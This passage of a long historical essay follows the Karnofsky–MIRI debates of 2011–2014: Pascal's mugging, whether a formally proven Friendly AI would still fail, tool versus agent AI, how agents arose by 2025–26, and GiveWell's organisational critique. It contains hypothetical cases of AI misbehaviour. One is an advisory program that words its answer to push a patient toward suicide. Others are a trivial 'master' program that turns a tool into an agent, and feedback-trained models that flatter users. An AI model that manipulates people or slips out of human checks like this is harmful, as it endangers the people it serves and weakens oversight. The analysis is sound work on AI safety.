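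(0 × 1 + *X* × 1/*X*²) / (1 + 1/*X*²) = *X* / (*X*² + 1).

The action is worth about 0.1 if *X* is 10 but only about 0.001 if *X* is 1,000, so the mugger weakens his case by naming a bigger number. A donor who instead assumed a 99.99% chance that the claim was worthless would still value an action with *X* = 1,000,000 at 100, and would pay.

The formula gives this result because the error grows as fast as the claim. If the error stayed at 10 while *X* rose from 10 to 1,000, the adjusted value would rise from 0.1 to 9.9. Careful evidence can therefore support a very large claim, and the tests Karnofsky proposed to the institute were ways to produce such evidence.

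Shulman objected to the bell curve because it makes an action ten standard deviations better than average almost impossible, with odds of about 1 in 10^23, yet history includes a few enormous successes, such as the eradication of smallpox. He wanted a distribution with "fatter tails", which gives extreme results a small but realistic chance. Karnofsky answered that he hadn't endorsed any particular distribution, and that his point was closer to the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Shulman agreed that donors should combine an estimate with what they already know, but the two disagreed about how much to discount a huge claim, and neither had a way to settle it.

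When Karnofsky rejected the argument from tiny probabilities in February 2011, the institute's representatives said that other people might use it on their behalf but that they didn't. Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that a large payoff doesn't make a probability small, as *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy* summarises. A later LessWrong comment, *Pascal’s Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, adds that in any large effort that must either succeed or fail, one extra dollar raises the chance of success only very slightly. That doesn't make the effort a Pascal's mugging if the effort as a whole has a good chance of success.

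*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a much later essay, reports that people who work on AI safety tend to put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10%, 20% or 50%. In their view, figures like these mean the danger isn't Pascalian, but the figures don't measure how likely any particular charity is to prevent it. Karnofsky already took the danger seriously but doubted the institute. In January 2012 he wrote that its representatives now implied they could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining to him in detail how they would use it.

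## Karnofsky's argument that a carefully checked Friendly AI would still probably fail

In his correspondence with Tallinn, Karnofsky had mostly argued that the institute's research would be useless. In May 2012 he argued that the research, if it affected the risk of human extinction at all, would increase it. He expected a Friendly AI to end in disaster even if its builders were extremely careful. He also thought the institute was ignoring a safer kind of AI, and that its picture of the future was too specific to be likely. He didn't claim to have refuted the institute, because he found its arguments too vague for that.

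### How a checked design could still fail

Karnofsky asked his readers to suppose that the institute has built an AGI far more intelligent than any human. The institute has a formal argument that the AGI's goals are Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people have checked it. The institute then switches the AGI on. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be about as bad as what an Unfriendly AI would cause. Goertzel had doubted that anyone could produce such a proof, but Karnofsky expected a catastrophe even if everyone believed the institute had one.

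He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure. Instead he quoted a comment by the LessWrong user Wei Dai, who compared the problem to cryptography. Cryptographers often prove that a scheme is secure, and then someone discovers that the proof contains a mistake or used the wrong definition of "secure". This still happens after decades of research on how to write such proofs. Wei Dai expected a proof of Friendliness to be much harder to get right, and thought nobody would have decades to improve the methods.

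Karnofsky thought this understated the danger, because a design could also fail in ways that Wei Dai hadn't clearly separated. The table shows four kinds of failure, with made-up examples about an AI meant to keep people healthy.

| What is wrong | How it causes a disaster | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The values | The AI does what its programmers meant, but they didn't foresee the consequences | It forbids everything that carries a risk of injury |
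| The formalisation | The mathematical definition doesn't match what the programmers meant | It counts recorded illnesses, so it stops doctors from recording them |
| The proof | The definition is right, but the AI doesn't actually satisfy it | A mistake in one step hides a case in which the AI drops its goal |
| The model of the world | The AI has the right goal but false beliefs | It gives everyone a drug that it wrongly believes is harmless |

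The 100 experts would be most useful for finding mistakes in the proof, since they could check it line by line. They couldn't determine by logic alone whether the definition matches what people want. They would also struggle to test the AI's beliefs because, as Karnofsky pointed out, a flaw in them might not show until the AI had already changed the world a great deal.

In June the institute published its answer on AI design, Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). A commenter there listed ways a cryptographic scheme can be insecure even after 100 researchers have checked the proof. The proof may assume exact numbers, while real computers round them. It may ignore how long a calculation takes, which an attacker can sometimes use to work out a secret key. The heat and radio waves from a chip can also leak information.

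Karnofsky's main worry was that the institute's plan offered no second attempt, whereas cryptographers can replace a scheme after somebody breaks it. He believed that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, meaning outside tests of whether a plan is working. He called the AI's launch "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

Karnofsky's 90% figure requires a lot of pessimism if only four things have to go right. If they are independent, each needs about a 44% chance of failing to produce that total risk. With a 10% chance each, the total is only 34%. But each of the four covers many separate decisions, and if a design depends on 22 independent decisions that are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 10%. The institute believed that a small error could be fatal, so it had little basis for calling Karnofsky's estimate absurd. But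 his argument doesn't show that the risk is 90% rather than, say, 60%.

### The institute's answers on proof

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. He thought doom was certain without any proofs, but that an AI might work if the team could prove its goals would stay stable while it modified itself. He argued that most goals that seem good would still kill everyone if an AI pursued them reliably, so safety depended mainly on proving the right thing. He suspected that Goertzel had invented the caricature of the institute using mathematics to hide from life's uncertainty.

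Yudkowsky then asked how Karnofsky could be 90% sure that all those careful people would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated, but that the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, so the amount to learn about those values is limited. He said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem with human-level intelligence and "no penalty for guessing wrong".

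The question about the 90% is fair, but anyone who gives the rest of this answer concedes Karnofsky's main point. A lock with a six-digit code has only a million combinations, so anyone with enough time can open it, but someone who gets a single try has a one in a million chance. The institute's problem might be finite in the same way, and a wrong guess at launch would carry the largest possible penalty.

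Muehlhauser replied in July, agreeing that Friendly AI was very hard and adding reasons of his own. The best researchers available might not be clever enough, or nobody might be altruistic enough to build a Friendly AI instead of one that would make them ruler. The idea might even be incoherent, since there is no proof that an agent can steadily pursue a fixed set of preferences about the world, whereas the human brain is proof that general intelligence is possible.

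Muehlhauser nevertheless thought the objection was weak unless Karnofsky could identify a safer kind of AI. Otherwise it meant only that a theory of Friendliness would reduce the risk without removing it, which the institute had always said.

This overlooks the option of not launching the AI. Switching on a machine with a 10% chance of success makes sense only if humanity's chances without it are worse than 10%. The institute may have believed they were, because it expected someone else to build an unsafe AGI, but that prediction needs its own evidence. Karnofsky's objection therefore matters even if no safer kind of AI exists.

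Researchers have since returned to the hope of proving AI systems safe, in a somewhat different form. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro reject the idea that developers must treat AGIs as black boxes, and want researchers to extract what a network has learned and describe it formally so that people can reason about it. They also want safety built into the physical and digital systems an AGI might use, on the assumption that the AGI is hostile. Proving that a machine can't misuse a particular device is less ambitious than proving that it has good values.

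*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* urges extreme scepticism about claims that formal proofs will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, including claims about how drones and DNA-synthesis machines will behave in the real world. A proof about a drone's software is only as reliable as its description of the motors, the weather and the people nearby. Wei Dai had a similar worry about definitions in 2012.

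### Software that only advises

Karnofsky's alternative was an AI that doesn't act. Google Maps considers possible routes, scores them by factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky called software like this a tool, in contrast to an agent, which carries out the option it scores highest. He described both as two-step programs:

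| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Use the existing data to work out which action would score highest on some measure | The same |
| Step 2 | Explain the action, its likely effects and the alternatives to the user | Carry out the action |

Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to change anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason for it to deceive anyone, though it might misunderstand a question and recommend something foolish. He distinguished this kind of tool, which has no goals, from an "Oracle AI", which he took to mean either a machine that people lock up and question because its goals are dangerous, or one whose goal is to answer helpfully.

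He thought this should be the default picture of AGI, because practically all existing software either worked this way or easily could. IBM's Watson, for example, could list its best answers to a quiz question with a score for each instead of speaking one. He also suspected, with less confidence, that all intelligence involves scoring possible actions before taking one. If so, programmers could leave out the part that acts. Some routes to AGI, such as copying and enhancing a human brain, might not allow this, but most of those routes wouldn't allow programmers to write in Friendly goals either.

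A tool this capable could also provide the missing feedback loop. People could ask it what would happen if an agent pursued a proposed set of goals, and find problems before building the agent.

Karnofsky was therefore troubled that the institute seemed to assume an AGI would be an agent. People had often referred him to a 2008 paper by Omohundro for evidence that an AGI would have certain goals. But the paper defines an AI as a system that has goals and tries to achieve them by acting in the world, and Karnofsky doubted that an AGI would be such a system.

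### Would a tool stay a tool?

Supporters of the institute had told Karnofsky that AGI would almost certainly come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims. Self-improving programs hadn't led to many intelligence explosions so far, and a programmer could let a tool improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop. He also expected any software capable of such improvement to be a very useful tool already. As he had told Tallinn, a program can learn chess by trial and error because it can simulate the whole game, but it can't simulate the whole world to test whether a change has made it more generally intelligent.

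Another objection was that a tool would need to gather information, and that gathering information is a kind of action. Karnofsky's tool would work with the data it had. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend a way to get them and explain why. People could gradually let it collect certain kinds of data without asking, once experience showed that this was safe.

The most practical objection was that a team might build an agent to gain power before its rivals did. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore the theory of Friendliness, because using it would slow the project. The sensible response was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a good answer to the institute's plan, and MIRI's later support for an international ban on AI development follows similar reasoning. But it also means tools are safe only if somebody can prevent people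 from turning them into agents.

Tallinn had made this point in his 2011 correspondence with Karnofsky. He imagined a "master" program that repeatedly queries an advisory AI for data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends that data. The advisory AI may have no goals, but the two programs together form an agent, and the master program is trivial to write. Tallinn also expected competing teams to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for humans.

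Karnofsky agreed that his tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. He worried more about its owner using it to take over the world than about somebody connecting it to a program that would act on its output. Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car, he wrote, unless the owner connects it to the controls, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He believed people would let software act only when they were very confident that it was safe.

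### What Yudkowsky thought the tool was hiding

Yudkowsky argued that the tool sounds simple only because Karnofsky described it in English. In 2011 Karnofsky had sketched it as a short program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it and reports the best. No real program can do this, because there are too many possibilities to check. A plan with 30 steps and ten options at each step has 10^30 versions, and a computer checking a trillion per second would need about 32 billion years. Even Google Maps has to take shortcuts. A tool's advice would therefore depend on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for.

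Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about 30 years to develop a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves, and they had to invent new mathematics and algorithms to do it. A tool that gave better advice than humanity's best experts would also have to do research and write programs, which makes it much less like a route planner.

He also thought the advice would be hard to explain. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold correctly. The designers could require plans that people can understand, but then the program has to predict how people will react to different explanations and choose among those explanations.

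A forum user gave an example of how this could go wrong. Someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that he will soon die of it and nothing can help. It predicts that this answer will drive him to suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost and make the prediction of his death accurate. This could happen with any program that chooses its words by their effects, even one without hatred or desires. If the program chooses its words that way, the second step of Karnofsky's tool contains a goal after all.

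Karnofsky tried to avoid this in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply. He imagined that someone had found a practical approximation of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy, then use fixed methods to print it and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until its policies looked safe and only then carry one out by other means. They could automate more of the process as they gained confidence.

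Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can't represent the kind of goal Karnofsky wanted. AIXI predicts what its sensors will receive, and its goals concern those signals, so nobody can give it a goal about the outside world. Its predictions come from a huge collection of programs that may describe the world in ways no human would recognise. Asking a program about a plan's effects is also harder than it seems. If a plan would rescue somebody's grandmother from a fire but destroy her music collection, the program will single out that loss only if its model of what matters includes music. If it lists every effect instead, the list will be too long to read.

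Karnofsky pointed out that he couldn't understand Google Maps's internal calculations either, yet it makes useful predictions and explains them with a map. He said software developers had repeatedly solved such problems by testing and improving their programs, and asked why AGI would be different. Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which everyone picks a different comparison and insists on it. His counterexample was the program that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could work out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways to understand it.

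Yudkowsky made the stronger case about AIXI, which doesn't fit Karnofsky's purpose. But Karnofsky wasn't proposing to build AIXI, and he was right to ask for examples of software for which developers needed proof in advance because testing had failed. A commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software. These examples show that people check much more carefully when mistakes are serious, but not that a theory can replace testing. The same commenter believed developers still run small pieces of such software in isolation.

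Much of Yudkowsky's reply concerned a different question, whether the institute would still be useful if Karnofsky was right about tools. He said he would want nearly the same team to build a safe tool, because the tool would also need an accurate model of the world and of what its user wanted. He compared doubting this to thinking that an expert who improves orange sales couldn't do the same for bananas.

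He also denied that the institute had been negligent in not discussing tools. AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky hadn't seen them as the obvious solution, and plenty of software acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell shares within microseconds. Human advice is often too slow or too expensive. A commenter noted that two well-known researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, did expect tool AI, so the idea wasn't eccentric.

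Muehlhauser added that even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. He acknowledged that Karnofsky hadn't claimed tools alone would solve the problem.

### Would "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" turn out to matter?

Finally, Karnofsky objected that the institute's scenario depended on many things being true at once, including a sudden jump to AGI before weaker AI had transformed the world. He put the chance at more than 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

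One of his reasons was that programmers often can't separate intelligence from helpfulness. They judged Watson by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and Apple's Siri by whether it was useful. If developers call a system intelligent only when it does what they consider good, something like Friendliness might gradually become part of any successful AGI.

Karnofsky didn't multiply his two estimates, but doing so shows how little hope they leave for the plan. Suppose there is at most a 10% chance that the distinction matters and, if it does, at most a 10% chance that a carefully checked launch succeeds. The chance of both is at most

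0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

This figure excludes futures in which the distinction is irrelevant, many of which could turn out well, so it isn't humanity's overall chance of survival. It also excludes other ways the institute might help, such as warning people or giving other developers a useful theory. The figure would be much smaller if it accounted for the chance that the institute would build an AGI at all, let alone the first one. Whether a 1% chance of saving the world is worth taking also depends on the chance of failure. On these figures, a launch in a world where the distinction matters is at least nine times as likely to be a disaster as a success.

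The multiplication could be too pessimistic if Karnofsky counted the same doubt twice. If he expected a launch to fail partly because the institute's whole way of thinking might be wrong, the chance of success would be above 10% in cases where that thinking is right. Both figures were also based on intuition, and he said that the most likely futures were ones nobody had thought of.

Muehlhauser answered that the institute's case was broader than it looked and didn't depend on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks because people can easily copy and modify them, that they wouldn't necessarily do what humans like, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome. He gave the example of a "computing overhang", in which the hardware for AGI is plentiful before anyone has the software. The number of AGIs could then grow from one to 10 billion as fast as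 people could copy the software.

This is a sound argument for worrying about AI, but it doesn't show that the institute's particular research would be relevant. Ten billion new AGIs in a short time would also be a very sudden change, even without self-improvement, so the example is closer to a hard takeoff than Muehlhauser suggested. He also said a Friendly AI team wouldn't commit to one approach, and that part of its job would be to work out which research was likely to become obsolete because of later developments.

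Karnofsky accepted that this broader mission weakened some of his objections. But he thought it raised the standard the institute had to meet, because donors can check whether a team has solved a specific problem much more easily than whether it is good at thinking about AI risk in general. He didn't change his mind about tools and still considered the institute's approach more dangerous than ordinary software development.

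Later developments have partly supported Karnofsky's argument. Training language models on people's judgements of their answers makes the models more useful and better behaved, much as he suggested, though it can also teach them to flatter their users. The terms "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" have largely disappeared, but the problem they described has become more prominent since 2012, so his figure of over 90% looks too high.

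### How tools became agents

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, an essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had at first assumed AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying about AI's values. The difference between tools and agents had seemed likely to be one of them. He changed his mind as he got to know researchers and saw how they received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. His argument lost some indirect support, since he could no longer take the experts' silence as a sign that they knew something the institute didn't, but the question of what kind of AI people would build remained open.

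By April 2023 anyone could talk to a general AI system that mostly answered questions. In the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one commenter thought both sides had been "fairly wrong", because the systems were far more general than supporters of tool AI had expected but hardly acted on their own. Another was sure that development was heading towards agents, and promised to admit being very wrong if in five years the best systems were still "basically autocomplete" and nobody had coordinated to keep them that way.

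It took less than five years. In 2025 and 2026 AI companies sold agents that browse the web, operate other software, and write and run programs, taking many steps in a row without a person approving each one. The commenter had also mentioned learning continuously from experience. Whether agents do this is less settled, because developers usually leave a model's weights unchanged while people use it.

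The design of these agents partly supports each side. Many consist of a language model and a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts it for the next action, performs that action and returns the result. Karnofsky was right that developers could separate choosing an action from performing it, and that a powerful general system could exist first as a tool. The system didn't need to rewrite its own code to become powerful and general, and nobody had to give it an explicit utility function. But the simple program closely resembles Tallinn's "master", and developers attached it almost as soon as the models were good enough to make it useful. They now also train models specifically to complete long tasks, so the capacity to act no longer comes only from the attached program.

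Karnofsky was clearly wrong about how cautious people would be. He imagined that only someone greedy and short-sighted would release an agent before being sure it was safe, but ordinary companies do it. Some have sold web-browsing agents while warning that malicious pages can mislead them. Companies have also connected route planners to cars, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities.

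Yudkowsky's point about the burden of relying on human advice explains this better. The writer Gwern Branwen later developed it into the general claim, quoted in the 2023 discussion, that tools will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents. A programmer who has to approve every command saves much less time than one who can leave the agent to work. Many coding agents ask for permission by default but let users turn this off. That resembles the gradual trust Karnofsky had in mind, except that each user decides when to stop checking, often for convenience.

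Yudkowsky's prediction that people would struggle to understand a machine's reasoning also holds up well. A language model can clearly explain its advice, but nobody can be sure that the explanation describes what produced the advice. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to show its options and scores, but current models don't work that way even when they only answer questions.

Yudkowsky called understanding what the user wants one of the "magical" parts of Karnofsky's proposed tool, meaning that nobody had explained how it would work. AI models have since become quite good at this through training, without the mathematical theory he thought a safe design would need, though he cared most about machines much more intelligent than people. Companies employ AI safety specialists, as he said they should, but much of the specialists' work consists of experiments on existing systems, which is closer to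 Karnofsky's approach.

Recent history gives little support to Karnofsky's charge that the institute was steering developers towards the more dangerous design. Companies built agents because customers would pay for them, and did not use the institute's theory of Friendliness to do it.

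## GiveWell's 2012 verdict on the organisation, and the institute's response

In the second half of his May 2012 post, Karnofsky asked whether the institute was the kind of organisation a donor should bet on. GiveWell's usual method didn't suit the institute, so he thought a donor had to weigh the general competence of its staff heavily.

Karnofsky used only information the institute had made public. GiveWell endorsed the decision not to recommend the institute, but he asked readers to attribute the specific arguments to him alone. Sinick, Kruel, Amodei, Beckstead and Muehlhauser commented on his draft. Muehlhauser told him that his complaints were generally either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this admission as a significant point in the institute's favour.

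Karnofsky offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. Muehlhauser designated three texts totalling less than 14,000 words: Yudkowsky's essay on tool AI, a long comment about recent reforms, and *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, which Muehlhauser published that July.

### Vague arguments and missing tests

Karnofsky had read most of the institute's enormous output without finding a clear answer to any of his three main objections. One of the institute's major goals was to make people aware of the danger from AI, so he thought its failure to argue clearly reflected badly on its general competence.

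Muehlhauser agreed that the arguments were often vague. He said that writing out hundreds of arguments and replies precisely took a lot of money and time, and that Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence would cover only a small part of what researchers had worked out in conversation. This explains why much of the case remained unwritten, but Karnofsky wanted answers to only three basic objections.

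He also accused the institute of resisting feedback loops and passing up chances to prove itself through the endorsements and products he had suggested in 2011. He welcomed its new strategic plan and monthly reports, but he thought their goals were either very basic, such as designing a new website, or too vague to measure, such as publishing more papers. He had not seen the institute admit that its achievements so far fell short of its ambitions and explain what it would change.

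In reply, Muehlhauser said that commercial products would distract the staff from their main work, and that quick tests were hard to find for research whose results might not matter for 30 years. He conceded that the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. He also said that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which worked on the same long-term questions, had many peer-reviewed papers and several major awards. That example supports Karnofsky, because it shows that a group with a distant goal can still let outsiders judge its work. But publishing would have tested the staff's ability much better than it tested the plan, since a reviewer can judge whether a theorem is correct and interesting without knowing whether it will help anyone control an AGI decades later.

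### Did the institute's staff reason better than other people?

The institute and its supporters often implied that they were unusually rational, or at least that they understood rationality unusually well. In 2012 the institute was spinning off a group to teach rationality, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). When Karnofsky asked for evidence, people referred him to the *Sequences*, Yudkowsky's long series of essays. He had read nearly all of them, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he said that enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player wouldn't show that their writer could play basketball. He would have been more impressed by successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations or accumulated wealth and power.

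Karnofsky thought this confidence was already causing problems. When outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, it often seemed to blame their reasoning rather than re-examine the arguments. It also seemed to hire people who already shared its views and to listen mainly to them.

Muehlhauser still believed the staff were more rational than most people, but said they had often overestimated themselves, and that he had too. He called the institute's past leaders "pretty irrational" about developing the organisation. He helped launch CFAR partly because he thought the institute's own staff needed to become more rational.

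Muehlhauser disputed Karnofsky's way of measuring rationality, because psychologists had found that rationality only weakly predicts success. Karnofsky answered that it strongly predicts success among people as well educated and financially secure as most of the institute's supporters. Muehlhauser replied that the psychologists had studied privileged Westerners too, and wondered whether Karnofsky meant something different by "rationality".

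A made-up example shows why the strength of the link matters. A donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a group is unusually rational. She also thinks that an ordinary group has a 10% chance of achieving something impressive in ten years. If an unusually rational group has a 20% chance, ten years without an impressive achievement lower her estimate only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 47%.

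If an unusually rational group has an 80% chance, her estimate falls to 18%. On Muehlhauser's view, the missing achievements are therefore weak evidence against the institute, but his view provides no evidence for the institute's high opinion of itself.

One LessWrong reader thought both men could be right, because psychologists mostly test for obvious errors, such as letting a random number influence an estimate. The reader believed that different, more practical mistakes held back the forum's members. The institute's own management soon provided examples of such mistakes.

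### The handbook for beginners

In his comment on Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser compared the institute before September 2011, when he joined the staff, with the institute in May 2012. Some of the changes were:

| Before September 2011 | May 2012 |
|---|---|
| Very few peer-reviewed publications | More due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |
| No strategic plan | A plan that the board had approved |
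| No donor database, or a badly broken one | A comprehensive database |
| No list of the research problems it was working on | A long list with references |
| Very little direct management of staff | Regular meetings with the director, who saw everyone's work logs |
| Almost no detailed records of what major projects cost | Detailed tracking wherever possible |
| The institute ignored its accountant's advice | It was putting that advice into practice and looking for a bookkeeper |

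The strategic plan came out in late August 2011, just before the period Muehlhauser was describing. He added that some improvements had begun earlier, and credited many of them to Amy Willey, who had introduced monthly board meetings in 2010. He said the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function", but didn't claim that it now looked impressive.

Yudkowsky commented that none of this could have happened without more money than the institute had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He had written the list of research problems in 16 hours, and several other new resources in 10 to 25 hours each. A donor database, a strategic plan and basic financial monitoring were all standard advice in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. When he became executive director and called the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their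 advice. He said that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate.

Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant something narrower. He said he had always known he couldn't run the organisation, and the people he hoped would do it hadn't succeeded, but donations had kept the institute alive long enough to take a chance on Muehlhauser. This is compatible with what Muehlhauser said, because the reforms were cheap but the institute still needed money to pay the person who thought of them.

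A commenter with long experience of small charities said that they often take years to discover the obvious, and that the institute had been no worse than usual. Yudkowsky had read the beginners' handbook when he was founding the institute in 2000. Someone familiar with the old management added that staff had spent between 400 and 1,800 hours on earlier attempts at a strategy document, and had given up each time because it was taking too long. The institute's leaders had therefore known some of the right advice and tried to follow it.

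Another commenter suggested, more worryingly, that if the institute had ignored well-known books about running a charity, it might also be missing something basic when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Someone replied that they doubted the two were closely related, and Yudkowsky had never claimed to be good at managing people. Finding good mathematical problems is a very different skill, but Karnofsky's complaint about selective listening applies to both, because an organisation that never calls its own advisers probably isn't asking enough experts to criticise its research either.

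### The stolen $118,803

In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the institute, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky thought a theft this large relative to the organisation's size indicated a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both. He had also seen no satisfactory public account of what had happened or how the legal case was going.

The institute hadn't hidden the theft. According to a LessWrong reader, Vassar sent an email in December 2009 saying that someone had taken advantage of the institute's trust and that legal action limited what it could say. The reader understood that a single contractor had had the necessary access to the accounts. The loss also appeared in the institute's tax filing, according to *SIAI*, a forum review of its finances.

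The same review found an older bookkeeping error. The filing for 2006 gave an opening balance of $95,105, which was $70,179 less than the previous year's figures implied. No money was missing in that case, and someone had probably left some expenses out of one part of the form. Still, records like these would have made a real loss harder to notice.

In 2012 Muehlhauser admitted that the institute had monitored its money so little that the thief could take the whole sum before anyone noticed. He dated the theft to 2010, but both Karnofsky and the review of the tax filings give 2009. He said that the institute had won court judgments for much of the money, with the other side's agreement, and was seeking the rest. He also said that it had combined its bank accounts and that three or four people now checked them regularly. He didn't say how much of the money the institute had actually received.

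A reader's friend, an accounting student, said he would never donate to an organisation without independently audited accounts. Muehlhauser replied that the institute was hiring a bookkeeper to make its records acceptable to an auditor, and that donors could earmark gifts for an audit. Yudkowsky said small charities usually began outside audits only when donations reached $2 million a year, and that the institute had recently passed an examination by the tax authorities.

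Muehlhauser also worried that donors would punish the institute for its honesty. He knew of another charity that had lost more money to theft and told nobody. Someone involved in the institute's decision explained that the board had expected the embarrassment but reported the theft anyway, partly because people who steal from charities often move from one to the next until somebody prosecutes them. The board deserves credit for reporting the theft, but doing so doesn't answer Karnofsky's complaint about weak controls. That complaint mattered more for this institute than for most small charities, because an organisation that hoped to keep dangerous research secret would one day have to restrict and monitor access to much more than a bank account.

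### The gap between the goal and the daily work

Karnofsky also noticed that the institute seemed to spend most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. Its staff wrote LessWrong posts and taught rationality, and Yudkowsky was working on popular books. If the aim was to make more people rational so that they would eventually support the cause, Karnofsky thought it was even more important to check whether the institute had any special insight into rationality.

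Muehlhauser confirmed that the institute had concentrated on building a movement. He thought that before a serious team could start work on Friendly AI, the institute had to attract at least a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. He mentioned the *Sequences*, the institute's annual conference and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky popular with mathematicians and programmers. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but didn't think they were enough to justify a donation.

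In the discussion of Muehlhauser's reply, one reader asked how donors could know that they weren't paying for endless recruitment. Another answered that persuasion was itself progress for an organisation trying to stop people from building something dangerous. That is a good defence of the institute's warning, but not of its plan to build a Friendly AI, because somebody eventually had to do the research.

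MIRI made technical research its main activity in 2013, while CFAR and other groups took over much of the teaching and community work. It had not yet reached the budget Muehlhauser had described, as its expenses were still only $1.65 million in 2015. It hadn't formed a full team to build an AI, but the change suggests it could have started the theoretical work earlier on a modest scale.

### Would the mission be better off with less money?

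Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute and thought that, given its finances at the time, withholding money would probably help its mission more than donating would. He accepted that it should have some funding, but he thought it would have less reason to improve if donors gave regardless of its performance. He also favoured withholding money because he believed the institute's approach to Friendly AI was dangerous.

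For donors who wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction, he suggested a donor-advised fund, which holds money for charity until the donor recommends where to send it. He rejected the idea that people should support an organisation merely because nobody else worked on the same problem. He warned that when people imagine what a charity might achieve, they tend to think of famous successes and forget the many charities that accomplished little.

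Muehlhauser replied that improving an organisation costs money, and that reforming the institute was probably easier than replacing it. He argued that it already had donors, a community of supporters and experience with an unusually difficult mission, though he acknowledged that a new organisation would start without the institute's bad reputation. He also objected that the company running a donor-advised fund could legally ignore the donor's wishes, but withdrew the objection after looking into the companies Karnofsky had named.

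Wei Dai asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation good enough to pursue the institute's broader mission, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within ten years if donors waited. This was the right question, because withholding money helps only if it pushes the institute to improve or the money later goes to something better. Other teams took up the technical problem within a few years, but those at OpenAI and DeepMind hardly depended on small donors.

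Karnofsky compared the institute with every charity that asked for money, while Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky mostly compared it with other groups working on AI risk. An organisation can be the best of a handful and still be a poor choice among thousands. The right comparison depends on whether preventing extinction matters so much more than everything else that other charities are barely relevant. Muehlhauser leaned towards that view, and Karnofsky rejected it.

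The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* reprinted the organisational charges. One commenter on the post thought the charges merely summarised what many people on the forum already believed. Another, who had often heard that the institute was a good place to donate, found the criticism very persuasive.

### The recorded conversations of 2013 and 2014

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of the October 2013 meeting between Karnofsky, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. Karnofsky began by admitting that he often told Amodei and Steinhardt that MIRI had a bad strategy, without really knowing what it was doing or why. He wanted to know whether MIRI should mainly aim to build its own Friendly AI or produce research for everyone, whether the research would be valuable in either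 case, and whether MIRI was attracting the right people.

Yudkowsky said a Friendly AI had to come from a project that had, from the start, been far more concerned about safety than any existing one, though not necessarily from "MIRI's basement". He had never had much hope of approaching an ordinary AGI project at the last moment with results that would make its machine safe. MIRI's research was therefore still meant for such a special project, but he no longer insisted that MIRI would run it.

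Muehlhauser explained that he had turned to technical research partly because nobody else was doing it, and partly because it attracted more brilliant people and more academic interest than strategy research did. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and thought safety work might still be useful if developers added it later. Amodei questioned why an image-recognition system, for example, would have to be designed with safety in mind before anyone could use it in a safe AI. By this point the discussion was mostly about the research itself, whereas in 2012 Karnofsky had questioned whether the institute was doing much research at all.

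The older disagreement about extinction continued. *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records that Karnofsky preferred the term "global catastrophic risks" and didn't distinguish these very sharply from threats to humanity's existence.

### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

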